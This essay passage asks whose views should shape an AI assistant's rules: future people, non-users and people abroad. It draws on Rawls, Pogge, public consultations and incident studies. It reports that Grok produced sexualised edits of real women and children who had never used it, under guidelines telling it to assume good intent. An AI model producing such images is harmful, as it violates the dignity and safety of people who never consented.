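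Setälä prefers several representatives of the future, who would meet among themselves and then argue their case in a forum of randomly chosen citizens. If the company appointed both the person an insurer had rejected and a patient whose illness a profile had revealed in time, each would notice when the other exaggerated. This should work better against misrepresentation than against negligence. Setälä concedes that claims made for future people are unlikely to carry much weight if they go against the interests of most people present. Rivalry between representatives also does little good if the company picks two agreeable people. Letting outside bodies choose, perhaps a privacy regulator and a patients' association, would help.

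The most practical of Thompson's ideas for a company is probably the *posterity impact statement*, in which a government would have to justify any damage to future citizens' democratic capacities and show that no less restrictive option would achieve its purpose at reasonable cost. If the same test were extended to the profile rule, the company would have to explain why it had rejected limited profiles, which leave out addresses and medical details. Compared with full profiles, these leave each of the six users 2 worse off, or 12 in total, and each of the four outsiders 5 better off, or 20 in total. The company would struggle to argue that the users' loss is unreasonable.

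A trustee with one vote in ten would have lost, but a trustee who could demand such a statement might well have got the rule changed. A company might tolerate this modest power for longer than a veto. Thompson also suggests a power to suspend decisions, which is close to the delaying power of Israel's commissioner, whose office lasted a single term.

The company could still write a bad statement and go ahead. Thompson thinks trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much, and the record of real offices supports that. But the record also suggests that giving these offices more power may mean they don't last as long.

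### People who could speak for themselves

A company that has appointed a trustee for the unborn might be tempted to appoint one for non-users and foreigners too, because one well-paid spokesperson for "people abroad" would cost far less than writing to them in fifty languages.

Byskov and Hyams do not support this. They propose hypothetical acceptance only where actual acceptance is impossible, and keep Saward's test for everyone else. The two non-users at home can accept or reject a person who claims to represent them. The company would have to write to them to find out which they choose, and it could ask them about the profile rule in the same letter.

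A stand-in is also likely to miss some of the concerns of the people they represent. Setälä cites the political theorist Anne Phillips, who argued that policies made for an excluded group without its participation are unlikely to address all of its concerns. Byskov and Hyams similarly hold that men alone cannot properly represent women, partly because they lack relevant experience. If men cannot properly represent even the women they live with, a privacy lawyer in California will not know which details would endanger somebody in a country the lawyer has never visited.

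In some cases a spokesperson is better than silence. The non-user abroad may be hiding from the local police and unable to answer a letter safely, and some people will remain out of reach however hard the company tries. But even someone in hiding may be able to choose an organisation they trust, tell it what to say and replace it if it gets the message wrong. For people the company hasn't found yet, a trustee could fill in until they are found. The appointment should then end, and the company should not decide for itself whether it has looked hard enough.

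## Whether people who do not use a system can be left out

Looking for non-users costs money, and a company may doubt that it owes them a say. An argument by Steingrüber and Baum seems to support this doubt, although they had users in mind.

### A vegan supermarket

They distinguish two complaints about an AI's values. One is that whoever sets the values claims *authority*, the power to give people reasons to act by issuing commands, as a teacher can with pupils. The other is about *coercion*, which restricts what people are free to do. Coercion is the more pressing worry, because an assistant that won't buy meat doesn't order anyone to become a vegetarian.

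Like a supermarket that sells only vegan food, the assistant coerces nobody who can easily go elsewhere. Its refusal would be coercive if people had to use that assistant to shop, by law or in practice. Society could therefore prevent the coercion without a vote, by ensuring that people can always choose between several AIs with different values.

If that works, supporters of democratic methods can no longer say that a company needs a vote to avoid coercing people. They can still argue that people will be better off if they decide, because they know better than experts what is good for them. Steingrüber and Baum want more evidence for this, but the argument applies to non-users as much as to users. For example, a woman hiding from a former partner probably knows better than a panel of ethicists which details would lead him to her.

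### Ten companies and one address

The argument from choice doesn't apply to people like the Acme employees, who aren't using the assistant. A wider choice of products may even leave them worse off, because a user whose assistant refuses to compile a profile can switch to one that will.

Suppose ten companies decide independently whether to allow profiles, and each has a 10% chance of allowing them. The chance that at least one does is

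1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

If all ten followed a single rule that had a 10% chance of being permissive, the chance would be only 10%.

The same calculation can work in a non-user's favour. *AI Has No Rights* (Hodel and Kotut, 2025) cites evidence that many similar systems can together produce results that are unfair to particular groups and worse overall. If ten employers screen applicants with one system, anyone it rejects is rejected by all ten. If they use ten independent systems, each with a 10% chance of giving a particular applicant an interview, that applicant has a 65% chance of getting at least one. Variety therefore helps non-users who need only one system to accept them, but hurts those who need all ten to refuse.

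Steingrüber and Baum recommend safeguards against AI systems that are too uniformly aligned. Variation makes sense for rules about meat or tone, where the user bears most of the consequences. But people would be better protected if all systems refused to give out home addresses. Companies could differ on the first kind of rule and share a minimum standard on the second, though non-users would have an interest in who sets that standard.

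A company may need to justify its actions to people even when it doesn't coerce them. A defender of the argument might answer that a profile doesn't coerce its subject, who remains free to do everything they could do before. That is often true, but it is also true when a stranger reads your diary and puts it back.

### The people in Grok's pictures

The clearest recent case involves Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. A new feature let users alter online photos of real people with requests such as "put her in a bikini", according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026). Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January 2026 people were using it on a mass scale to undress women and children. This could happen to women who had never used Grok.

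The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts it reviewed, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the figure at just over three million when it included men and children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that the Center did not separate altered photos of real people from images that users created from text alone, so its total doesn't show how many people were victims. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) analysed more than 20,000 Grok images and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them. About four in five of those people appeared to be women.

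xAI's published guidelines banned Grok from helping anyone who clearly meant to exploit children sexually. But they also told it to "assume good intent" when users asked for images of young women, according to Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have “good intent”*. OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar section called "Assume best intentions". In its example, a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without a lecture. That company's future customers can still decide not to smoke, but a woman in a photo has no similar choice and suffers the consequences if the presumption is wrong.

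It is hard to say how many of the images resulted from that guideline. The other rule, which let users undress real people in photos, had a more direct effect, and the company could change it. On 9 January, xAI limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which did little to protect people from subscribers who wanted to edit their photos. Five days later, X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people.

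The restriction did not end the problem. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the platform. Marsh argues in *Sexualized images on X* that non-consensual AI images on X go well beyond Grok. If so, a better rule for one chatbot protects people only partly, because a single permissive product is enough to do the harm.

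### How often outsiders are the ones harmed

Grok could be an exception. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from two public databases and records who was harmed and how. It counts people as *interacting* if they used or built the system directly and on purpose, and everyone else as *non-interacting*. Most incidents harmed non-interacting people.

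The most common cause was malicious use, with 198 incidents, often involving deepfakes. Problematic collection or use of data appeared in 86, and false statements by the AI in 56. False statements were the most frequent source of harm to people who interacted with a system, so an ordinary test of whether a chatbot makes things up will mostly protect its users.

The figures probably overstate the difference. Deepfakes attract press coverage, and Li and colleagues accept that such incidents may be over-reported. The databases also record single events, so they miss slow harms such as psychological dependence on a chatbot, which may fall mainly on users. Where a report left the outcome unclear, the researchers assumed the worst case. In an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system.

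Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to a real difference between generative AI and older systems. The contrast may also depend on who counts as interacting with a system. A job applicant who uploads a CV to a screening system is in one sense using it, but the employer chose the system and decides what to do with the result. Even if deepfakes are overrepresented among the incidents, the incidents show that harm to non-users is common enough for companies to expect it when they write a rule.

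### Leaving it to the law

A company could accept all this and still deny that non-users need a say. Pedestrians don't help design cars, but speed limits protect them, and they can sue a driver who hits them.

This is a good reply for cases like Grok's. The women needed somebody to stop the images, and a vote among X's users might well have gone against them. Law can also act before the harm occurs. In September 2026, Britain's communications regulator warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026). Li and colleagues conclude that outside bodies will probably have to reward or enforce safety work that protects people other than the user, because developers have little reason of their own to do it. Their evidence supports regulation at least as much as consultation.

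But pedestrians vote for the parliament that sets the speed limit, so the reply still gives non-users a say through their government. Even where that government can regulate the company, non-users are likely to wait for it to act. X had changed Grok's rule by mid-January, amid a public outcry and several official investigations. In October, Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) was still carrying news of Ofcom's own investigation.

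Some harms are also legal. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported Musk's statement that Grok's operating principle was to obey the laws of any given country or state. If a company does whatever the law permits, non-users are protected only from harms that lawmakers have already prohibited. Many places have laws against sexual deepfakes, but an assistant may break no law when it assembles a profile of someone from scattered public facts.

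Compensation looks more promising in theory. If each of the six users paid 4, the company could give each of the four outsiders 6. That would bring the outsiders back to 0 and leave each user with a gain of 1, so nobody would be worse off than without the rule. In practice, the outsiders would have to know that somebody had profiled them before they could claim, and an applicant who never gets an interview because of a profile is unlikely to find out. Li and colleagues describe the routes open to people outside the system as indirect and inefficient, and give the example of copyright owners who have had to sue developers over training data.

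Payment also can't always replace permission. A stranger who photographed you through your bedroom window without permission and then sent you a model's usual fee would still have wronged you. For minor nuisances, payment or sensible regulation seems enough, and few people would want to be consulted about them.

Hodel and Kotut take nearly the opposite view. They propose that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them, whether or not those people are users. An operator would publish a statement of the system's purpose, values, risks and likely effects, then seek approval. People could file a complaint if the system affected them without their approval or in a way they had not approved, though a merely political or aesthetic disagreement might not be enough. The operator could also report an *approval score*, the share of affected people who had approved. If only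 the users approved the profile rule, it would score 6 out of 10.

Hodel and Kotut give the example of a teacher who wants a chatbot to grade essays. Parents approve or refuse on behalf of their children, and if some refuse, the school can do without the chatbot or add a second one with different values. The second chatbot helps only if the pupil's family, rather than the teacher, chooses which one grades the pupil's essays. This ideal requires something close to universal consent, and Hodel and Kotut concede that it is infeasible in practice. But the complaint procedure could work without the rest of their proposal, and it would give non-users a way to challenge a company before they could prove a loss in court.

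### Indirect stakeholders and the prison owner

*Value-sensitive design*, an approach that the researcher Batya Friedman pioneered long before chatbots, asks designers to find out early what matters to the people a technology will affect. These include *direct stakeholders*, who interact with the system or its output, and *indirect stakeholders*, who are affected without interacting with either. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of patients whose doctor uses a language model to take clinical notes. They may never see the model, but a mistake in the notes could change their treatment.

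The definition is very broad. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, test it on software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge who uses the software is a stakeholder, which seems right, but so is the owner of a private prison, who will make more money if the software overpredicts reoffending. If designers should value the views of every stakeholder, they should value the owner's views about how to judge defendants, which seems absurd.

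Under the profile rule, the insurer that reads the profiles is in a similar position to the prison owner. It gains from the rule, so it is affected, and the all-affected principle would appear to give it a say too. Ajmani and colleagues want a definition that separates moral obligations from financial ones. That definition would need careful drafting, because a person the insurer rejects also has a valid financial complaint.

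In practice, designers limit themselves to *key* stakeholders, those whom the technology affects significantly. *Reflections and New Directions* suggests looking for people who are poorly represented in the design or most likely to suffer harm, but says there is no formula for choosing them. The choice is therefore left to the company, and people it overlooks may not know that it made one.

Researchers have begun to ask such people what they think. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and people whose work or writing feeds AI systems. They define secondary stakeholders as people who influence AI but have no direct contract with an AI system. They looked for enough information to make a decision, a real chance to agree or refuse, and some power over the outcome, each of which depends on the one before.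 The people who supplied data mostly had little of any of the three.

One of them, whom the researchers call Sabrina, moderates an online community as a volunteer. She objects to companies training language models on the community's posts, but she can refuse only by leaving. She insists that staying does not mean she consents. Her case strongly supports critics of the argument from choice, because she would have to leave a community she cares about rather than the AI system. Women who worry about deepfakes have a similar option, which is to keep every photo of themselves off the internet.

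In a happier case, Falen, a mental health specialist who annotates therapy sessions for an AI company, knows what the work is for and can turn down sessions that are too distressing. This suggests that consent is possible when a company has a manageable number of contributors and deals with them directly.

Twelve interviews can show what kinds of complaint exist, but not how common they are. The researchers recruited through research groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, where people are likely to know and care about AI. They also required recent involvement in AI research, development, advocacy or data work. The participants' work went into AI systems, so their views may differ from those of someone who had never thought about AI until a stranger used a chatbot to find their address.

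A larger group can be consulted. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) collected proposals from lay people about who should reduce the harms of generative AI in the media, and used language models to condense the proposals for policymakers.

### Whom the consultations counted

Companies that have asked the public about AI values have mostly not tried to find non-users. In the best-known early attempt, in 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that the 1,002 participants were representative of US adults by age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and the researchers trained a model on the statements with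 the broadest support.

Huang and colleagues screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI by asking whether they had read news about it or discussed it with family and friends. Pilots without this filter had produced problems with the data, even after the team tried other ways of explaining the topic. The researchers did not expect the filter to cause much bias, because 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023.

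Somebody who had only read an article could pass this filter, so it did not strictly test use. But it would presumably have excluded many of the 42% who had neither heard of ChatGPT nor used it. The practical reason for the filter is understandable, since people can't write good principles for something they have never heard of. They could still say whether a stranger should be able to get their home address from a computer, and a consultation about effects on other people could ask that instead.

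The scoring method gave minorities more weight than a majority vote would. Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group likely to agree with it by the share of the other. They kept statements that scored above roughly 0.72. Suppose the six users and three living outsiders had voted on the profile rule, and the software had put the outsiders in a separate group. The rule would score 1 × 0 = 0 and fail, although it would win a majority vote by 6 to 3.

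Non-users would get this protection only if they took part and the software identified them as a group. If they made up a tenth of each of the two groups and all rejected a rule that everyone else liked, the rule would score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass.

The wording of the principles could also leave out non-users. One participant wrote "Never sexually harass", and the moderators changed it to "The AI should never sexually harass users." The edited version does not cover the women in Grok's pictures, as the original would have. The moderators were probably just tidying the wording, and in 2023 it was natural to think of a chatbot as harassing the person it was talking to.

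OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed a broader group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 chatbot requests and explained their choices. All had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time.

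That is a respectable figure, but participants judged each response in isolation. OpenAI says they did not weigh one principle against another, and gives the example of someone judging whether a chatbot should write erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. The exercise also may not have led them to think about wider social effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. Harm to non-users often consists of such effects. Someone might reasonably prefer the most helpful answer to a single request for an address but not want assistants to answer a million such requests.

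Participants varied in how much they used AI, but OpenAI reported agreement by section of the Model Spec and not separately for users and non-users. An average can hide a large difference between the two groups. If nine in ten participants were users who agreed with the model 85% of the time, non-users could agree only 35% of the time and the overall figure would still be 80%.

A follow-up study, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at people's reasons, using the criteria that the original participants had written or rated for each response. The researchers checked the results with 685 of those participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. In one request, a manager who thought women were too emotional to lead wanted to avoid hiring them without getting sued. The women who might apply were the people at risk, but none of them was in the conversation.

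Participants sided with the women. They rated it a fault if the model treated legality as enough reason to comply, and they wanted it to challenge the stereotype. This is some evidence that people can protect outsiders without being outsiders themselves. But when Hitzig and colleagues reduced the criteria to a compatible set of four, they kept a warning about the manager's legal risks and a reminder that women leaders are good for business, but not a clear moral objection to discrimination, which participants had also favoured. The two criteria described here appeal to the manager's self-interest, which will persuade a manager only while discrimination is bad for business.

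### Asking the same person twice

There is little direct evidence of how much users and non-users disagree about AI behaviour. The simplest way to get some would be to ask both groups how an AI should handle the same requests and compare their answers, allowing for differences in age, education and country. If the answers matched, consulting only users would at least not change the advice a company received.

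A match might be misleading, though, because people are users in some situations and outsiders in others. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day can still have their photo altered by Grok. The six users in the example might think differently if they imagined a suspicious landlord looking them up. A better experiment would randomly assign people to judge a request either as the person making it or as the person it concerns. If people who imagined being profiled wanted a much stricter rule, consultations that show only the user's side of a conversation would be biased, however many non-users they recruited.

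To test the argument from choice, researchers would need to track what users do after a company tightens a rule. If most people who wanted a profile gave up, one company's restraint would protect outsiders fairly well, but if they moved to a permissive rival, only a common standard would help. To test the reply about law, researchers would need to know what share of harmed non-users discover the harm, how long they wait for a remedy, and whether it puts them back where they were. They can't learn this from incident databases, which contain only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

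Such findings should matter to anyone who values giving people a say mainly because it leads to better rules. They would matter much less to a consent theorist, who does not count survey answers as permission.

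## Whose idea of the reasonable applies to people in other countries

Consultations about AI values tend to exclude people by country or language. The 2023 exercise on chatbot principles asked only Americans, and OpenAI's later survey required participants to read English. Contractualists seem better placed to include foreigners, because they can ask what a farmer in Laos could reasonably reject without consulting the farmer. They still need a standard of what is reasonable, however, and Rawls drew his from democratic societies.

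Rawls wanted citizens to settle basic political questions by *public reason*, which means giving reasons that others can accept without sharing one's religion or philosophy of life. He drew this idea from the public culture of constitutional democracies, where people at least profess to regard each other as free and equal. Americans have some reason to accept rules based on that culture, but it is less clear why a farmer in Laos should accept them.

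### Seats for peoples or for persons

Rawls (1993), in *The Law of Peoples*, tried to solve this by using the original position a second time. Once each society has principles for its own institutions, representatives of peoples meet to settle how peoples should treat one another. A veil of ignorance hides from them the size of their people's territory and population, and its strength. Rawls expected them to choose familiar principles: peoples are free and equal, and they should keep their treaties, stay out of each other's affairs, fight only in self-defence and honour human rights.

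Rawls thought that some non-liberal societies would choose the same principles. Such a society, which he called a *well-ordered hierarchical society*, is peaceful, respects basic human rights and has laws that its officials sincerely and reasonably believe serve the common good. It may have a state religion, and its members need not have equal political rights or free speech as liberals understand it. But officials must let people dissent at some point and give them a conscientious reply.

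Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, philosophers who built on Rawls's method, wanted a single original position for the whole world that represented every person. *Rawls and the Global Original Position* (Chen, 2023) quotes Beitz's view that the veil of ignorance "must extend to all matters of national citizenship". Beitz argued that countries had become so dependent on one another that humanity was already one system of cooperation. Pogge called nationality "one further deep contingency", like race or social class.

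Rawls accepted that a global original position might produce the same principles as his own. But he thought its basis was "too narrow", because it treats everyone everywhere as a free and equal individual and so builds a liberal idea of the person into the procedure. In a 1999 book he added that it would commit liberal governments to steering every other society towards liberalism. Chen replies that someone can accept the procedure without accepting any particular result, let alone a foreign policy. This answers the 1999 objection but not the earlier one, which concerns the procedure itself.

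Beitz (2000) observed in *Rawls's Law of peoples* that nobody could tell how far the two approaches agree on policy until someone had worked out a global theory in as much detail as Rawls's. For an AI company, though, it is fairly easy to find a case where they lead to different policies.

### What a person abroad could object to

Pogge points out in *The Incoherence Between Rawls's Theories of Justice* that the interests of individuals do not count at all when Rawls's peoples choose their principles. Each representative protects a people's independence, its equality with other peoples and the stability of its institutions. Pogge finds it hard to explain why individuals' interests are left out, because liberal and hierarchical societies are both supposed to care how their members fare.

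Under the limited profiles, each user gains 3 and each outsider loses 1. Suppose that the person abroad would instead lose 5, because the local police can work out where a critic lives from an old school and an employer, even without an address. If only people in the company's own country have seats, Scanlon's pairwise comparison still allows limited profiles. If everyone in the world has a seat, the person abroad's objection of 5 outweighs any user's 3, so the company must not go ahead.

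If peoples are the parties, the comparison no longer includes the loss of 5. A government that wants to find its critics might be happy with the profiles. Rawls didn't design his theory to judge a company's privacy rule, and he would probably have left this one to each country's law, as long as that law respected a minimum set of human rights. His minimum includes life, security, some liberty of conscience and the right to emigrate. The person abroad could therefore object if the police used a profile to imprison them for their beliefs, but probably not if an employer used it to turn them down for a job.

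Pogge also notes that Rawls gives no representation to societies that are neither liberal nor decent, including those he calls outlaw states. Rawls thought that other peoples have duties to the populations of outlaw states, though not to their rulers. Still, a dissident in serious danger from the police is quite likely to live in a country without a representative.

Even where a representative exists, it can be hard to say whom they represent. Pogge asks whether the Kurds, the Sami or the Maori count as peoples, and whether one person can belong to several. If a company asked "the Turkish people" about its privacy rule, a government would answer, and many Kurds would not regard that answer as theirs.

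In an earlier paper, *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge (1994) complains that people in different countries have very unequal chances to influence the international decisions that shape their lives. His main subject is wealth. He thinks Americans must be able to justify to a Mexican why they should have far better prospects merely because they were born on the other side of a border. A Mexican could ask an AI company in California for a similar justification of a rule about what strangers may learn, and place of birth would be a poor reason for not having consulted them.

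### The charge that "reasonable" means "liberal"

A global original position takes better account of people in other countries, but it relies on assumptions they may not share. Rawls describes traditions in which people are first members of a family, community or religious body, and have rights mainly so they can carry out their duties within it. Someone from such a tradition might not recognise themselves in a procedure based on what each individual stands to lose.

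Suppose a village keeps a genealogy going back fifteen generations, and its elders decide who may hear it. One villager uploads a copy, and an AI assistant will now recite it to any user who asks. Perhaps a curious user gains three times as much as each villager loses, so users have the stronger claim when people are compared one at a time. The villagers might answer that the genealogy was never any one person's to share or withhold, so adding or comparing personal losses leaves out the wrong entirely.

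A contractualist can try to restate this in individual terms by saying that each villager has an interest in the village keeping control of its records. That may raise the loss above 3, but the contractualist has then decided what the villagers' objection really is, and the villagers may think the restatement leaves something out.

Rawls denied that his theory was merely Western. He thought that whether it was depended on its content, and that it asks other societies only for what they can "reasonably grant without submitting to a position of inferiority". But this defence relies on the word "reasonably", whose meaning is in dispute. Chen also questions the procedure, because in Rawls's account liberal peoples draw up the principles and hierarchical peoples can only accept them. Chen compares this to liberal peoples legislating for the world.

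Chen's solution is to show that freedom and equality are no longer specifically Western ideas. Chen examined the constitutions or basic laws of China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Thailand and Myanmar. All except Saudi Arabia's contain a general guarantee of equal freedom and basic rights, and Saudi Arabia's at least mentions human rights. Constitutions are weak evidence of what people believe, and several of these governments jail people for speech that their constitutions protect. But the texts make it awkward for those governments to dismiss equality as a foreign idea, and local dissidents can quote them.

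Rawls is also inconsistent in how far he accommodates people who reject liberalism. Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, asks why nonliberal societies abroad should be accommodated when nonliberals at home are not. An AI company that followed Rawls might adapt its assistant for a country with a state religion but refuse the same adaptation to a congregation in Ohio with identical beliefs.

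### A majority that wants names

Letting each society decide for itself what is reasonable is one possible response to the charge of liberal bias, but it can leave minorities unprotected. In a country where nine in ten people follow one faith, most of them might want the assistant to tell anyone who asks which of their neighbours attend the services of a banned sect. The sect's members would object. If "reasonable" means whatever most people there find reasonable, their objection fails because the majority thinks it unreasonable. By the same standard, the majority could veto any international rule that protected the sect.

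This seems a decisive reason to set a limit that does not depend on local opinion. Even Rawls, who wanted to avoid imposing liberalism, would not have allowed the assistant to name the sect's members. He required hierarchical societies to let every religion practise in peace, and he wrote that a people's right to independence does not protect it from condemnation when it violates its minorities' rights.

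The argument supports a minimum but leaves open how high to set it. Suppose the assistant withholds the names but refuses to help a member of the sect write an essay criticising the state religion. Rawls's minimum probably permits that refusal, because he let hierarchical societies give their members unequal religious freedom, provided that people could emigrate. A right to emigrate is of limited use to someone whom no other country will admit. Someone choosing behind a global veil, who might turn out to belong to the sect, would probably want the assistant to help with the essay. The two versions therefore agree on the worst case but disagree about the essay, which is a request that an assistant is much more likely to get.

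### What two Southern coalitions asked for

Not all critics of the current distribution of power over AI reject universal standards. In July 2026, just before the UN Global Dialogue in Geneva, two coalitions issued a joint statement. The Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) dates it to 3 July. One coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum, describes itself as 45 civil society organisations from the Global South, and the other, the Global South Alliance, is a network of 26 from Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*.

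They say that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". In the full text, which CIPESA (2026), an African technology policy organisation, published as a member, they argue that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. Communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water, but have no power to shape the result. The coalitions made five demands:

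- Companies should stop treating the South as a source of raw materials and cheap labour, and should take precautions before they release new systems.
- Countries should share the costs of AI according to their responsibility and means, as they have agreed to do for climate change.
- Governments should suspend the sale and use of systems that threaten human rights, such as spyware and social scoring, and adopt a binding treaty on multinational companies.
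- Rules on data should respect each country's right to direct its own development, and communities' right to control data about themselves.
- Governments should fund a global public computing facility, a "CERN for AI".

Most of the coalitions' demands concern who owns and profits from AI, and few concern how an assistant should answer a question. The demand about data is closest to the village genealogy case. The coalitions want protection for "collective privacy" as well as strong personal rights, but a test that compares only individual complaints has difficulty accounting for collective privacy.

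They reject a single set of rules for cross-border data but want a "globally agreed minimum floor" for things such as decent work and a plurality of knowledge. Later in July, both coalitions and three others wrote the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which describes international human rights law as "the essential framework for consensus". That counts against the idea that the North imposes every universal standard on the South.

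This evidence is only moderately strong, because advocacy organisations are not the populations they speak for. The same report says that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation at the Dialogue, and that 2.2 billion people are still offline. Governments of developing countries make a similar complaint. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) says that a handful of large economies cannot decide AI governance alone. More seats for governments would help people abroad only if their own governments represented their interests.

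### A hundred Americans

A well-meant democratic reform in one country can make the imbalance worse. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, objects that AI companies write their *model constitutions*, the documents setting out the values and rules their systems should follow, without formal democratic oversight. Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council for the United States, which would work like this:

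1. A representative group of 100 people from across the country serves for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI.
2. The members choose three constitutions, without writing any themselves. AI companies, research organisations and petitioners with 100,000 signatures put forward the candidates.
3. Federal agencies make it a condition of their contracts that a model follows one of the three.
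4. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, checks how models trained on each constitution perform and can ask the Council to amend it.

Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so. Large firms and nonprofits would probably start to prefer models that meet the same standard, which would extend the Council's influence beyond the government. Frazier presents this as an advantage, and it may well be one for Americans. Frazier makes no provision for people abroad, although the same commercial pressure could easily spread the three constitutions to other countries.

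Some foreigners would have a strong claim against the Council. If a US consulate used an approved model to screen visa applications, the applicants would be subject to rules they had no part in choosing. They would be entitled to a say even under the all-subjected principle, which excludes people who are merely affected.

The claim is weaker for people whom the constitutions reach through the market. The Council wouldn't order anyone in Jakarta to do anything, and a firm there could buy a different model. But the firm's choice doesn't protect someone in Jakarta whom another person looks up. And Frazier expects companies to comply partly because many customers outside government would choose the approved models.

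Allocating the Council's seats by world population would be an odd remedy, because Americans would hold about 4 of the 100 seats and the other 96 members would help decide what the US government buys. Some less demanding duties seem fair. Before the Council votes, the Center could test each candidate on requests about people in other countries, in their languages. The Council could publish its reasons for thinking a rule acceptable to those people. It could also let foreigners sign the petitions, a point Frazier leaves open.

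Frazier would let companies keep selling models with other constitutions, so they could use the Council's three constitutions in the United States and different ones abroad. Whether that is worth the effort depends partly on how much people's preferences differ between countries.

### How far countries differ

The PRISM survey gives some idea of what people in different countries want from AI. It asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to imagine telling an AI how to behave and to write two to five sentences of instructions, roughly comparable to a very short constitution. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) sorted the answers by the values people mentioned. Truthfulness appeared in 49% of them, and no other value appeared in more than a quarter.

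They then looked for differences between groups, allowing for traits such as age, gender and education. These are the regional differences they highlight, in percentage points:

| Region | What people asked for | Difference from other respondents | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germanic Europe | Prudence, such as admitting uncertainty | +21.4 | 5.5 |
| Nordic countries | Customisation | +19.2 | 5.2 |
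| Central and Eastern Europe | Customisation | +8.7 | 4.2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | A variety of viewpoints | −8.0 | 3.4 |
| Latin America | Truthfulness | −13.3 | 5.1 |

The two largest differences are substantial, since only 18% of all respondents asked for prudence and 12% for customisation. The others are about as large as differences between people who may be neighbours. For example, men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a helpful and friendly assistant, and people with a graduate or professional degree were 10.7 points more likely to ask for truthfulness.

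People also disagreed about safety restrictions. Of the 11% who mentioned them, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them and the rest had mixed feelings. The only group difference Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale highlight here is that men were more negative, which appeared under only one of their two ways of coding the answers.

These findings are tentative. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had no hypotheses in advance and examined 13 values against many personal traits, so a few of the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. Two people coding the same answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The participants were English-speaking online workers. Although the study covered 75 countries, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale report only two from South America and one from Africa, which is very little evidence for a finding about sub-Saharan Africa.

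The survey is also a poor guide to the profile rule. Only 41 of the 1,500 respondents mentioned privacy, 30 of them clearly in favour. Respondents wrote whatever came to mind first, and they answered as users, not as people a stranger might look up.

People in different countries can also agree on a word but mean different things by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe the Global AI Dialogues, in which Michel Hohendanner and colleagues (2025) studied the views of laypeople in Nigeria, Germany and Japan. Participants in all three countries wanted AI in education to be accessible. To the Nigerian participants this meant that its output should be good, while to the German and Japanese participants it meant that the AI should adapt to the learner. If a company asked people in all three countries whether a rule was "reasonable", they might also understand that word differently.

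### A default for each country

Separate national defaults would let a company respect such differences without deciding who is right. Governments already emphasise different values in their AI rules. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026) compares six jurisdictions and lists social stability and state security among China's priorities, innovation and liberty among those of the United States, and public participation among Brazil's. National defaults suit choices that mainly affect the user, such as how readily an assistant adapts its style, but a setting each user can change would suit those choices better.

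They work badly for profiles, because the user and the person they look up may live in different countries. The company would have to choose one of three rules:

- If it follows the user's country, a person in a strict country has no protection from users in a permissive one, and one permissive country may be enough to expose everybody.
- If it follows the other person's country, the assistant must first find out where that person lives, which is part of what the rule was meant to keep private.
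- If it follows whichever country is stricter, people get more protection, but a government could declare everything about its ministers private and stop foreign journalists from using the assistant to investigate them.

The third rule can do harm even though it leads to more refusals. A company could exclude public officials from the rule, but only by overriding some governments' idea of what is private.

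National defaults also do little for local dissenters. In the country with the banned sect, both the government and a referendum would probably choose a default that exposes the sect's members. Letting users change the default would help a member who wanted an honest answer about religion, but it would not stop neighbours from asking for members' names. The company could let individuals opt out of profiles, but it would then have a list of people who wish to stay hidden, which the police might want even more than the profiles.

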